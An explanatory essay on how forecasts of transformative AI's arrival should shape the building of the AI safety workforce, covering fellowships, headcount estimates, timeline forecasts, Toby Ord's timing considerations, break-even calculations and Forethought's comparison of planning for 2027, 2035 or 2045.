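# How short AI timelines should affect the building of the AI safety workforce

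## What the question is and how people enter AI safety work

AI safety is the effort to reduce the risk that advanced AI systems cause catastrophic harm. It includes technical research, such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities, as well as policy, law and advocacy. Some organisations exist mainly to bring people into this work. They teach courses, run training programmes, advise on careers and provide funding. All of them have to guess how much time there is, because a person still in training is of little use if the decisive events come first.

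Suppose a funder can pay for one of two programmes. A three-month fellowship would get trained engineers doing safety research within about a year. A school programme would interest sixteen-year-olds in the subject, and they would start work in six years, after two more years of school and four of university. The pupils may be cheaper to reach, and they have their whole careers ahead of them. But if AI remakes the economy in three years, they will still be at university. The funder has to choose without knowing when that will happen.

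Transformative AI means AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Timelines are beliefs about when it will arrive. Someone with short timelines thinks it is likely to arrive within about five years, or that this is likely enough to plan for. Field-building means recruiting, training, funding, connecting and placing people who work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, calls this capacity-building. Direct work is research, policy or other work on AI risk itself. A programme's lead time is the time from its start to the first useful work by the people it brought in, which is at least six years for the school programme.

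Field-builders argue that an hour spent bringing others into the field may yield many hours of direct work. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, by 80,000 Hours, gives the example of BlueDot Impact, a team of seven whose courses have reached more than 7,000 people since 2021. Nearly 1,000 of those people now hold full-time roles in AI safety. Many would have entered the field anyway, so the courses' impact depends on the number of counterfactual entrants, people who would have entered later or not at all without them. 80,000 Hours supposes that the courses made each of the nearly 1,000 around 10% more likely to join, which gives the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. That percentage is an assumption, and 80,000 Hours is itself a field-building organisation, but even 2% would give the equivalent of nearly 20 careers, more than BlueDot's staff of seven.

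### The route into the field

Researchers usually enter AI safety through an introductory course or a student group, then do a fellowship, then get a job. A course takes several weeks of part-time reading and discussion, much of it online. Student groups, such as Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, cover similar material on campus, and members may stay until they finish their degrees. Kairos, a small organisation, trains the students who run such groups.

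A research fellowship is a selective programme, lasting several months, in which newcomers do supervised AI safety research. MATS, one of the leading fellowships, began as a part-time project run by Stanford students. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek (2026) reviewed about three years of posts on hiring in the field and concluded that fellowships now seem to be the default way for researchers to enter it. She spent six months in the Astra Fellowship's track for field-builders. There are also policy fellowships, including a three-month one at the think tank IAPS, and the Tarbell Fellowship trains journalists to cover AI.

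The jobs at the end of this path are in non-profit research groups, universities, the safety teams of AI companies, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. People also get help along the way from career advisers such as 80,000 Hours, shared offices such as Constellation and LISA, and funders such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy.

An engineer who gets in everywhere at the first attempt takes roughly a year to enter AI safety work, counting a few weeks of study, three to six months of fellowship and a round of job applications. Few do, since many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, by Zurek's count. Junior entrants may also need a good deal of mentoring after they are hired before they can work without much supervision. Employers look for people who already can, because senior researchers who could supervise newcomers are scarce.

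The route into work outside technical research is less regular. Governments often expect hands-on experience from internships, and some posts require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a degree in law or policy. People who want to run programmes or manage operations have few fellowships to apply to, and Zurek thinks personal connections are their most promising way in. The one-year lead time is therefore a figure for engineers and researchers, not for everyone the field needs.

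### How many people work on AI safety

The best public count of people working in AI safety is more than a year old. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, September 2025) estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two people working half-time count as one). About 600 did technical work and 500 did governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. McAleese's estimate for 2022 had been 400 in total. 80,000 Hours writes that the field grew from a few dozen people in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, but the later number comes from McAleese, so it doesn't independently confirm his estimate.

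McAleese listed the organisations he could find, looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn presence and publications, and then made what he calls "an intuitive guess". His estimates have errors in both directions. He put Google DeepMind's technical safety staff at 30, which one commenter thought too low by at least ten, and Anthropic's at 40. His non-technical list includes OpenAI and DeepMind but not Anthropic. He lists some university groups and individual professors, but probably misses many academics who work on safety without labelling their research that way. His count of 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence seems too high, since a staff member there reckoned that perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant.

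McAleese's estimates are probably too low overall. Another commenter noticed that his new figures for past years were consistently higher than his old ones, and inferred that the current number of technical staff might be 50 to 100% higher than his estimate of 600, or 900 to 1,200 people. McAleese replied that part of the revision came from a change of method, which weakens the inference. He now assumes that each organisation has had its present size since it was founded. Because this inflates the figures for early years, his fitted growth rate for technical staff, 21% a year, is likely too low. His two headline totals, 400 and 1,100, imply growth of about 40% a year, though he also included more organisations in the second.

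BlueDot's numbers also suggest an undercount. If nearly 1,000 former students of a single course provider hold full-time AI safety roles, a field of 1,100 would include little more than 100 other people. Either the count is low or BlueDot defines AI safety roles more broadly, though growth since 2025 may explain part of the gap.

No comparable figure exists for 2026, and Zurek lists a reasonably reliable headcount among the things somebody ought to publish. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, offers only a columnist's rough estimate that the people working on safety at the AI companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Allowing for a year's growth and an undercount of up to half, the field probably has between 1,000 and 3,000 people at the end of 2026. By current estimates, the fellowships produce more than 2,000 people a year, about as many as work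 in the whole field.

### When transformative AI might arrive

Published forecasts now differ by more than twenty years. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, revises its dates every few months. Its most recent revisions are *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), one from August, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), posted on 10 November. The Forecasting Research Institute polls a panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records at prediction. Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast.

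Each of them forecasts a different event. Lee (2026) argues in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of forecasts, that the definitions matter. In the *State of AI Report 2026*, for example, the investor Nathan Benaich predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI (artificial general intelligence), so it is unclear how anyone could score the prediction a year later.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
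|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder: an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Mid-2028 (median of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
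| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April–May 2026, as reported by Lee | AGI: outperforms top-tenth experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2050 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system": passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, can assemble a model car and scores highly on set tests of knowledge and programming | October 2032 |

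The panel's median year assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely, so an unconditional median would be even later. The AI Futures Project forecasters disagree with the panel about how soon AI will advance, and different definitions don't explain the gap. They give roughly even odds within fourteen months to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is, if anything, a harder target than the panel's AGI.

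Their own view changed quickly. In April Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only a slight further shortening. Then METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. Their simpler extrapolations put the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. They assume that nobody deliberately slows development down, and they warn that they published in haste and may have made modelling errors.

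The evidence behind the November update comes largely from one company. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds that AI's performance on real research work lags far behind the extrapolations. From June to October, the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete in the company's own work with 80% success grew much more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario implied. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because Anthropic has not released the same detail. The two sides are partly describing different companies, so each could be right about the companies it describes.

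Other forecasts fall in between. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. In late November, Inc. Russia reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%.

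Forecasters' track records give some support to the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it rather less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to give somewhat less weight to the 2050 date. It is weaker evidence for 2027, because accurately predicting next year's models does not test a theory of what happens once AI does the research.

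Pupils who join the school programme in early 2027 start work in early 2033. That is about five years after the date the AI Futures forecasters think likely for a Superhuman AI Researcher, a few months after the Metaculus date, and 17 years before the panel's median.

It also matters which event ends the period in which new people can help. thezvi distinguishes three points: when a given capability arrives, when it affects the physical world, and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. A field-builder cares most about the third, but none of the forecasts in the table gives a date for it.

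### Why a median date is not enough

A forecaster's median is the date by which they think transformative AI is as likely as not to have arrived. Two people with the same median can still have reason to fund opposite things. For example, two invented forecasts might both have a median six years away. In the narrow forecast, transformative AI arrives in either five or seven years, with equal probability. In the wide one, it arrives in one, five, seven or 26 years, each with a 25% chance.

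The quantity to work out is the expected number of years that an entrant works before arrival. For each possible date, subtract the lead time, count a negative result as zero, and weight by the probability. Under the narrow forecast a pupil with a lead time of six years can expect half a year of work: nothing if arrival comes in year five, one year if it comes in year seven. Under the wide forecast the same pupil can expect a little over five years, almost all of it from the one chance in four that arrival is 26 years off. An engineer with a lead time of one year can expect five years under the narrow forecast and nearly nine under the wide one, but the wide one also carries a 25% risk that the engineer arrives too late to do anything. The median is six years throughout and reveals none of this. (The sum treats every year of work as equally valuable, which is a large simplification.)

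Real forecasts look more like the wide one. In reply to a reader's question, the AI Futures Project describes the uncertainty as spread over many later years, partly because computing power and the number of human researchers are likely to grow more slowly further out. If the next few years pass without transformative AI, the forecasters may therefore become less sure of the date. A funder who plans only for the median ignores both the chance that the pupils come far too late and the chance that they have decades. thezvi similarly considers any plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback if 2027 passes without transformative AI.

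## Toby Ord's 2014 analysis of when work is worth most

The time left affects which kinds of work are worth doing first, as well as how much work a recruit can do. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, explained why in July 2014 in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. The paper discusses dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, with advanced AI as the main example. Ord gave one reason to delay work and four to start early. For the following decade, he advised building up people and resources, working out what most needed doing, and leaving most research on specific risks until later. But he assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away.

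### The five considerations

The reason to delay is nearsightedness. It is hard to see what a distant danger will require, so people who work on it now may well work on the wrong thing. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She may learn that another risk mattered more, that policy work would have helped more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway. Her choice was reasonable, but she would have known better what to work on if she had spent those ten years later. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

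Course setting means checking whether effort is going in the right direction and redirecting it if not. This work is more valuable when done early. In Ord's example, a movement is training specialists in one particular risk when it should be training generalists, and it wastes less training if it switches sooner.

Self-improvement is also worth more when done early, provided the gain lasts without much upkeep. A degree taken near the beginning of a career, for example, leaves more years in which to use it. The same reasoning applies to gaining political influence, managing time better and making an organisation less likely to collapse.

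Growth means using work now to get more work later. Money invested at a few per cent a year buys twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting can increase the supply of labour faster than that, because some recruits recruit others. Ord thought a movement could grow by 10% a year or more until the people easiest to interest had joined, after which it would level off. He thought an extra early hour of movement building might well produce a hundred hours of work later. He warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its original values or fall apart.

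Serial depth is the length of a chain of steps that must be done in order. Builders, for example, cannot put up the second storey of a skyscraper before the first. If making AI safe needs a long series of discoveries, each building on the last, researchers have to start early, because a larger group starting later could not work on all the steps at once. Ord was least sure of this consideration. Examples from business suggested that a couple of years' head start was enough, and starting early makes people more likely to pick the wrong problem.

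Ord combined these considerations by asking which efforts would still be useful if predictions about the future were wrong. Money, political influence and committed people can be moved to whichever problem turns out to matter, but ten years of research on the wrong problem cannot. In a survey of 174 experts by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. With that much time, the movement could grow many times over, and it would be very hard to foresee which work would matter. The best career advice would therefore change over the decades, starting with movement building and course setting, then gathering flexible resources, and finally specialist technical work. He still wanted some early research, partly to find out whether a risk was real and partly because a movement with nothing concrete to show has trouble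 raising money and keeping members.

### The same considerations with a few years left

If transformative AI is three to five years away, there is little reason to delay safety work. Researchers can already test systems from the companies likely to build transformative AI, which nobody could do in 2014. They may still choose the wrong problem, but waiting another year to learn more would use up much of the time they have to act on what they learn.

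Growth loses even more, because it compounds. A movement that grows by 20% a year for thirty years ends up more than 200 times its original size, if it never levels off. After three years it is 1.7 times its original size. Self-improvement suffers in the same way: a four-year doctorate may finish too late, though a two-month course can still pay. Ord accepts this himself. Writing in 2026 in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published by a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, he lists founding a field, completing a PhD, building a movement and training promising students among the projects that mostly lose to quicker options over a three-year horizon. (He thinks the horizon is probably longer than that.)

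Short timelines have a mixed effect on the value of course setting. A correction has fewer years in which to help, but there is also less chance to correct a mistake later. A week spent checking a three-year plan takes little of the available time, but a two-year strategy review would take most of it.

Serial depth becomes more important when timelines are short. A two-year chain of steps fits easily into the decades Ord expected, but with three years left it has to start almost at once. Suppose a new safety test takes two years because it needs four six-month rounds of experiments, and the results of each round determine the design of the next. Funding four times as many researchers would allow more experiments in each round, and perhaps better ones, but the second round still could not begin until the first had finished. Extra people may even slow the work down at first. Ord refers here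 to *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks's book on software engineering, which is best known for arguing that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, because someone has to train them and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with.

Institutions have steps like these too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report on planning under uncertainty, warns that many of the preparations it describes may not be ready in time if human-level AI arrives between 2026 and 2029. AI may speed up some steps, such as writing code, but others have to wait for events. In an interview that 80,000 Hours summarises in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord says that even AI systems, whose many copies can pool their experience, cannot learn from events that have not happened yet.

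Field-building is itself a chain of steps. A sixteen-year-old has to finish school before starting university, however many recruiters a programme employs.

### The break-even horizon

A little algebra shows how much time field-building needs before it beats direct work. Let a year of direct work yield 1 unit. A year of field-building brings in n counterfactual entrants, each of whom does q units of work a year after a lead time of L years. If transformative AI arrives T years from now, the entrants have worked for T − L years and have done nq(T − L) units between them. (If T is less than L, they have done nothing.) Setting this equal to 1 gives the break-even horizon:

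T = L + 1/(nq)

If transformative AI arrives before then, the year of direct work was the better choice. If it arrives afterwards, the year of field-building was.

The numbers in these two examples are illustrative. A fellowship with nq = 1 and L = 1 yields one entrant who starts after a year and does as much as the direct worker would have done. It breaks even at 2 years. A school programme with nq = 2.5 and L = 6 breaks even at 6.4 years, because its entrants start after six years and then take less than five months to make up the unit. The table gives the total work done by the time transformative AI arrives, in the same units.

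| Years until transformative AI | One year of direct work | One year on the fellowship | One year on the school programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 6.4 | 1 | 5.4 | 1 |
| 9.3 | 1 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 15 | 1 | 14 | 22.5 |

The school programme beats direct work after 6.4 years, but it does not catch up with the fellowship until about 9.3 years. A funder choosing between the two programmes should use the later figure.

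Recruiting more people barely shortens the break-even horizon of a programme with a long lead time. If the school programme tripled its nq to 7.5, its horizon would fall only from 6.4 years to 6.1. The number of counterfactual entrants matters much more for the fellowship. If three in four entrants would have joined anyway, its nq falls to 0.25 and its horizon rises from 2 years to 5.

Figures for BlueDot Impact, the course provider, give a rough idea of realistic values. 80,000 Hours supposed that BlueDot's courses had made each person 10% more likely to enter the field, adding the equivalent of nearly 100 careers since 2021. Even if BlueDot had employed its present seven staff for that whole period of about five years, that would be about three careers per staff-year. If the lead time is one year and each entrant does as much direct work as a staff member could have done, the break-even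 horizon is about 16 months. If the courses made each person only 2% more likely to enter the field, it is two years and nine months. Both horizons are short, but nobody has measured either percentage.

### What the formula leaves out

The break-even horizon changes little when people leave after starting work, because few do so in the first months. Losing people during a long lead time matters more. If a tenth of the school programme's remaining pupils lose interest each year for six years, just over half are left, and the horizon rises from 6.4 years to nearly 6.8.

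Somebody also has to supervise the entrants, usually a senior researcher who would otherwise be doing direct work. If supervising a year's fellowship recruits displaces half a unit of direct work, the recruits have 1.5 units to make up, and the fellowship breaks even after 2.5 years. This work is lost at the start, so the loss matters most when there is little time.

Differences in quality can move the horizon either way. If the person deciding is an outstanding researcher, a year of their direct work is worth several years of an average entrant's, so q is small and the horizon moves later. A good organiser who would make a mediocre researcher may recruit people who are much better at research, in which case the horizon moves earlier. New entrants also tend to improve with practice, so an average over a whole career overstates the value of their work in the first year or two.

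Direct work also attracts recruits. Ord argued that early research could give the subject academic credibility and so draw in many more researchers. If a year of direct work also brings in entrants who do d units a year after the same lead time, the break-even horizon becomes L + 1/(nq − d). When d is 0.5, the fellowship breaks even after 3 years instead of 2, or after 4 years if the half unit of mentoring is included. If d is at least nq, the fellowship never breaks even.

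If an entrant would have joined later anyway, only the time gained counts as the programme's benefit. If the fellowship's one entrant would have joined six months later without it, the fellowship never breaks even. But the formula also understates the value of field-building, because it leaves out recruits who recruit others. Their recruiting adds a good deal over decades and very little over three years.

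Most of these omissions make the true horizon later, so the formula's answer is better read as a minimum than as an estimate. The formula also applies to one additional person's year of work, assuming everyone else's plans stay the same. At a long enough horizon it always favours field-building, but if everyone followed it, nobody would do the research that recruits are supposed to join. Cotton-Barratt's *How valuable is movement growth?* (2015) starts from the same observation that movement building cannot always be better than direct work.

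### Formal models of timing

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, replied directly to Ord in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). He pointed out that many people will get a chance to work on risks that arrive late, but only those working now can do anything about risks that arrive early. He compared an extra unit of work aimed at "AI soon", within 20 years, with one aimed at "AI later", 20 to 70 years away.

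Ord's first model covers only the direct effect of the work. Nobody knows how hard AI safety is, so he assumed that the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total effort. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 then helps as much as going from 200 to 400, and an extra year is worth less the more years others will put in. To compare the value of soon-work with that of later-work, he multiplied three ratios: how likely the soon scenario is compared with the later one, how well present work fits each scenario, and how much more total effort the later problem will receive. Small groups of colleagues estimated each ratio, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so by these estimates soon-work was about three times as valuable, even though the soon scenario was much less likely.

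The second model allows for growth by assuming that work attracts more work, so an extra 1% of work on a problem today leaves the total 1% higher from then on. This raises the value of present work on whichever problem has had less attention so far. By the median estimate, the later problem had already received three times as much work as the soon one. Multiplying the 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which makes later-work about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

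The estimates were very uncertain. Guesses at the effort ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30, and Ord noted that using a different colleague's figures could reverse the conclusion. The probability ratio is also out of date. If the two periods were now equally likely and nothing else had changed, the results would be 15 and 3, and both models would favour work done soon. The other ratios have surely changed too, since far more people work on the problem than in 2015, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

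Another way to study timing is to ask how fast a funder should spend. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a simple model in which donors decide once a decade how much of their money to spend on research and how much to invest. If the median AGI date is 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% of capital a year. If the median is only ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade. The model assumes that money turns into research instantly, so it leaves out lead times, which matter most when AGI is close.

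*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a more detailed model. A single funder spends on research and on influence over AI developers, and earns a return on the rest of its capital. Both kinds of spending increase preparedness. The chance of a good outcome follows an S-shaped curve, so improvements in preparedness raise it a lot in the middle of the range and little at either end. The funder chooses the spending schedule that gives the best chance of success, averaged over the possible arrival dates for AGI. The table shows roughly what share of its capital the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030.

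| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median AGI date 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

By their estimate, funders were then spending at most 3% a year. Cook estimated around 40 inputs and wrote that he had spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". They thought the model's biggest weakness was its poor treatment of research done by outsiders. Their estimate of the available capital included the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November, the month after they published. Later that month Cook ran the model with uncertainty about nearly every input, including the chance that capital shrinks. The best constant spending rate was then 4 to 6% a year, well below most of the rates in the table but still above what funders were spending.

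Faster spending doesn't have to mean less field-building, because the "research" that the funder buys in this model includes skilled researchers as well as their findings. Another model, by Cook and Corlouer, separates the two. It treats people, skills and trust as a stock that grows. The funder can draw down this stock to do direct work, but that work loses nearly two thirds of its value within two years. With a median AGI date of 2040 or 2050, the funder should use up to about 3% of the stock each year on direct work. With a median of 2030, the figure is 5 to 10%, so most of the stock is still left to grow.

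In every version of this alternate model, direct work peaks after the most likely year for AGI. This is less odd than it looks, because forecasts of this kind have a long tail and most of the probability lies after the most likely year. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* asked whether the result was a reason to reject the model, but a more serious problem is that the model's forecasts give AGI almost no chance of arriving in the first few years. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that a real chance of early arrival would mean more direct work at the start. They also assume that capacity grows by 40% a year at first, which is about the rate McAleese's two headcounts of the field imply and nearly twice his fitted rate for technical staff.

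*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) returns to nearsightedness by modeling when an AI developer should pause and move computing power into safety research. Knowledge gained early protects more of the development that follows, but it has longer to go out of date. Waiting is better only if stronger models make the research more productive and early findings would have gone out of date. In one scenario, even a threefold rise in research productivity does not change the best starting date. The comparison excludes learning that depends on calendar time, including the steps that must be done in sequence, which are a further reason to start early.

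## Which arrival date to plan for: Forethought's three dates and Ord's portfolio

A funder who doesn't know when transformative AI will arrive has to decide how much weight to give each possible date. Many people in the field weight a date by both its probability and its leverage, which is how much good a given effort would do if transformative AI arrived then. Someone who gives early arrival only a 20% chance may still plan mainly for it. If their work would do five times as much good in that case as in the others, early arrival gets more than half of the total weight.

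### The argument for planning around early dates

Part of the argument is Cotton-Barratt's point from 2015 that an extra researcher matters more if transformative AI arrives soon, because fewer people will have worked on its risks by then. An early arrival is also likely to be more dangerous, because safety research and regulation will have had less time to develop, leaving more risk to remove.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made this case in a reply to Ord's *Broad Timelines* on the forum LessWrong. He added that work is easier to aim at an early date, since less will have changed by then, and that people think better about near-term problems. He also expects work aimed at early dates to stay useful if arrival is late, while work aimed at late dates helps less if arrival is early. He estimated a 25% chance that AI research and development would be fully automated within two and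 a half years and a 50% chance within five.

Higher risk does not always mean higher leverage. If an early arrival made disaster almost certain, one more researcher could do little about it, and their work would matter more if a later arrival left the outcome uncertain. Greenblatt accepts that this part of his argument depends on how large he thinks the risk is.

### Forethought's comparison of 2027, 2035 and 2045

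Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) grants that early dates are more neglected and more dangerous, but adds considerations that favor later ones. Forethought calls it a rough research note and is less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. The note compares three cases, in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

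In the 2027 case, one of today's leading American companies very likely builds transformative AI, and progress afterwards is fast. Governments have barely adapted, and no binding international agreement covers AI. In the 2035 case, the United States probably still leads, though perhaps through different companies, and institutions have had a decade to get used to AI. In the 2045 case, China is as likely to lead as the United States, and progress after automation is probably slower.

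Forethought distinguishes two ways to improve the future. Takeover impact comes from reducing the chance that AI systems seize control from humanity. Trajectory impact comes from improving a future in which they don't, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. A footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, puts both into one formula, which in simpler notation is:

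Gain = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the chance of avoiding AI takeover, and K is the value of the future if humanity avoids it. K ranges from 0, a future after takeover, to 1, the best achievable future. The subscript 0 means without the work, and 1 means with it. The first half of the formula is takeover impact, and the second half is trajectory impact.

If a project raises the chance of avoiding takeover from 80% to 81% and changes nothing else, the gain is 0.0027 when K₀ is 0.27 but only 0.0021 when K₀ is 0.21. Arguments for early dates usually compare how much risk people can remove at each date, but leave out how good the future would be if takeover were avoided.

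To estimate K, Forethought's two authors separately guessed the probability of clearing each of four hurdles on the way to a future close to the best achievable. Each probability assumes that humanity avoids takeover and clears the hurdles above it in the table. A slash separates the two authors' estimates.

| Hurdle | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly all resources | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
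| No other catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a war between great powers | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Those people reach good conclusions and can act on them | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Resulting value of the future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

The 2035 future is 29% more valuable than the 2027 one by the first set of estimates and 54% by the second. Forethought rounds this to 30–50%. In the 2027 case, fast progress makes it easier for one company or government to pull far ahead and concentrate power. In the 2045 case, Forethought's main worry is that China and other authoritarian governments will have more influence.

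Forethought writes that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 first. It cares more about the general point that K belongs in the calculation. The authors agree on the order of 2027 and 2035, but their estimates of how good either future is differ by a factor of four or five. Most of 2035's advantage comes from the third and fourth hurdles, and one author calls the numbers for those hurdles "illegible guesses". The first set of figures also seems to contain an error, since its four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14.

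### Why workers and funders get different advice

By these estimates, a person has more leverage in the 2027 case only if they can remove 30–50% more takeover risk in that case than in the 2035 case. For example, someone who could lower the risk by one percentage point in 2035 would need to lower it by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027.

Forethought thinks that researchers and policymakers who already know the field may well manage this. They can start at once, and few other people could take their place. Many also work at or with the companies that would build transformative AI in the 2027 case, which makes those companies more likely to use their findings. By 2045 that advantage may be gone, especially if a government runs the leading project.

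Money is harder to use quickly. If arrival is close, a funder with billions of dollars will find few projects that can absorb it, because there has been no time to train the staff that new organisations need. With more years, organisations can grow and train their own researchers, and money and people can accumulate. At 20% a year, within the 10–25% range that Forethought gives for the effective altruism community's past growth, resources more than quadruple in eight years. Slower AI progress near the end might also give funders a long period in which to pay for human-level AI researchers, which they could "hire" in any number without a search. Forethought therefore advises funders concerned with AI takeover to plan for dates closer to 2035, although other donors and governments will have had longer to step in by then.

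For people who want to improve the future if humanity avoids takeover, Forethought tentatively advises planning for later still, around 2045. Their work only matters in that case, which Forethought considers more likely with a later arrival date. People will also understand the problems better by then, but Forethought is unsure whether they will be able to do more about them, since they may have less influence over whoever is building AI.

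Field-builders don't fit neatly into either group. They supply the skilled people who are scarcest if arrival is early, but like funders they need time. Forethought judges that outreach to school pupils and college students is much less valuable in the 2027 case than in the other two. The same is now true of research fellowships. When the note appeared in January 2026, the end of 2027 was nearly two years away. That date is now about a year away, roughly a fellowship's lead time, so the case for a new fellowship has to rest on what its fellows would do if arrival comes in 2028 or later.

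### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord thinks it is a mistake to choose between early and late dates. In *Broad Timelines*, which Forethought published in March 2026, he argues that nearly everyone should spread their probability over decades. Well-informed people disagree widely, and anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that people as well informed as they are must be wrong, even though the other side is right in about half of such disagreements. Forecasters are also less certain than their headline dates suggest. Kokotajlo, who is known for early forecasts, had a median of 2030 at the time for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050.

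Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range of three to 100 years. By transformative AI he means systems that could take over the world if they had the wrong goals and that are doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He gave the same median when 80,000 Hours interviewed him in July 2026. He expects growth in computing power to slow, and he points out that AI has recently improved most at tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Even so, he would not rule out arrival within nine months. The interview predates the November forecasts from Lifland and his colleagues.

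Uncertainty about the arrival date doesn't justify planning for whichever date one prefers, or waiting until the date is clear. In the interview, Ord compares the problem to that of a town near a volcano, where experts disagree about whether an eruption is one year away or ten. A year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But if the town only plans an evacuation and the eruption comes in ten years, it will have wasted time it could have used to build the earthworks.

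Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to put more effort into preparing for AI to arrive early than the probability alone would justify, because that is when the world will be least prepared. He suspects that people already working on AI risk have gone further and are betting on an early date, though it is hard to see everything the field is doing. He thinks the field as a whole should cover every plausible date, but each person can specialise. Somebody well placed to do useful work now should carry on, and somebody with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should not give it up just because AI might arrive first.

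### What this implies for field-building

Ord gives a book as an example of slow work. He reckons a book needs about five years to have a real effect, from planning it to people reading it. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. A quicker project has to be nearly as good to beat it. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. In other cases it is no longer the best, partly because direct work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later.

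In the Forethought essay, Ord writes that the field probably underrates slow work, including training students and building movements. His evidence includes Giving What We Can, which he and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage people to give much of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined in 17 years, and Ord credits them with thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. He asks funders, career advisers and movement builders to consider whether the field as a whole has the right mix, but he does not propose a share for slow work.

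The book calculation understates the loss when it is applied to recruits. A book may have most of its effect within a few years of publication, but recruits do their work gradually over a career, so the chance that they start too late accounts for only part of the loss.

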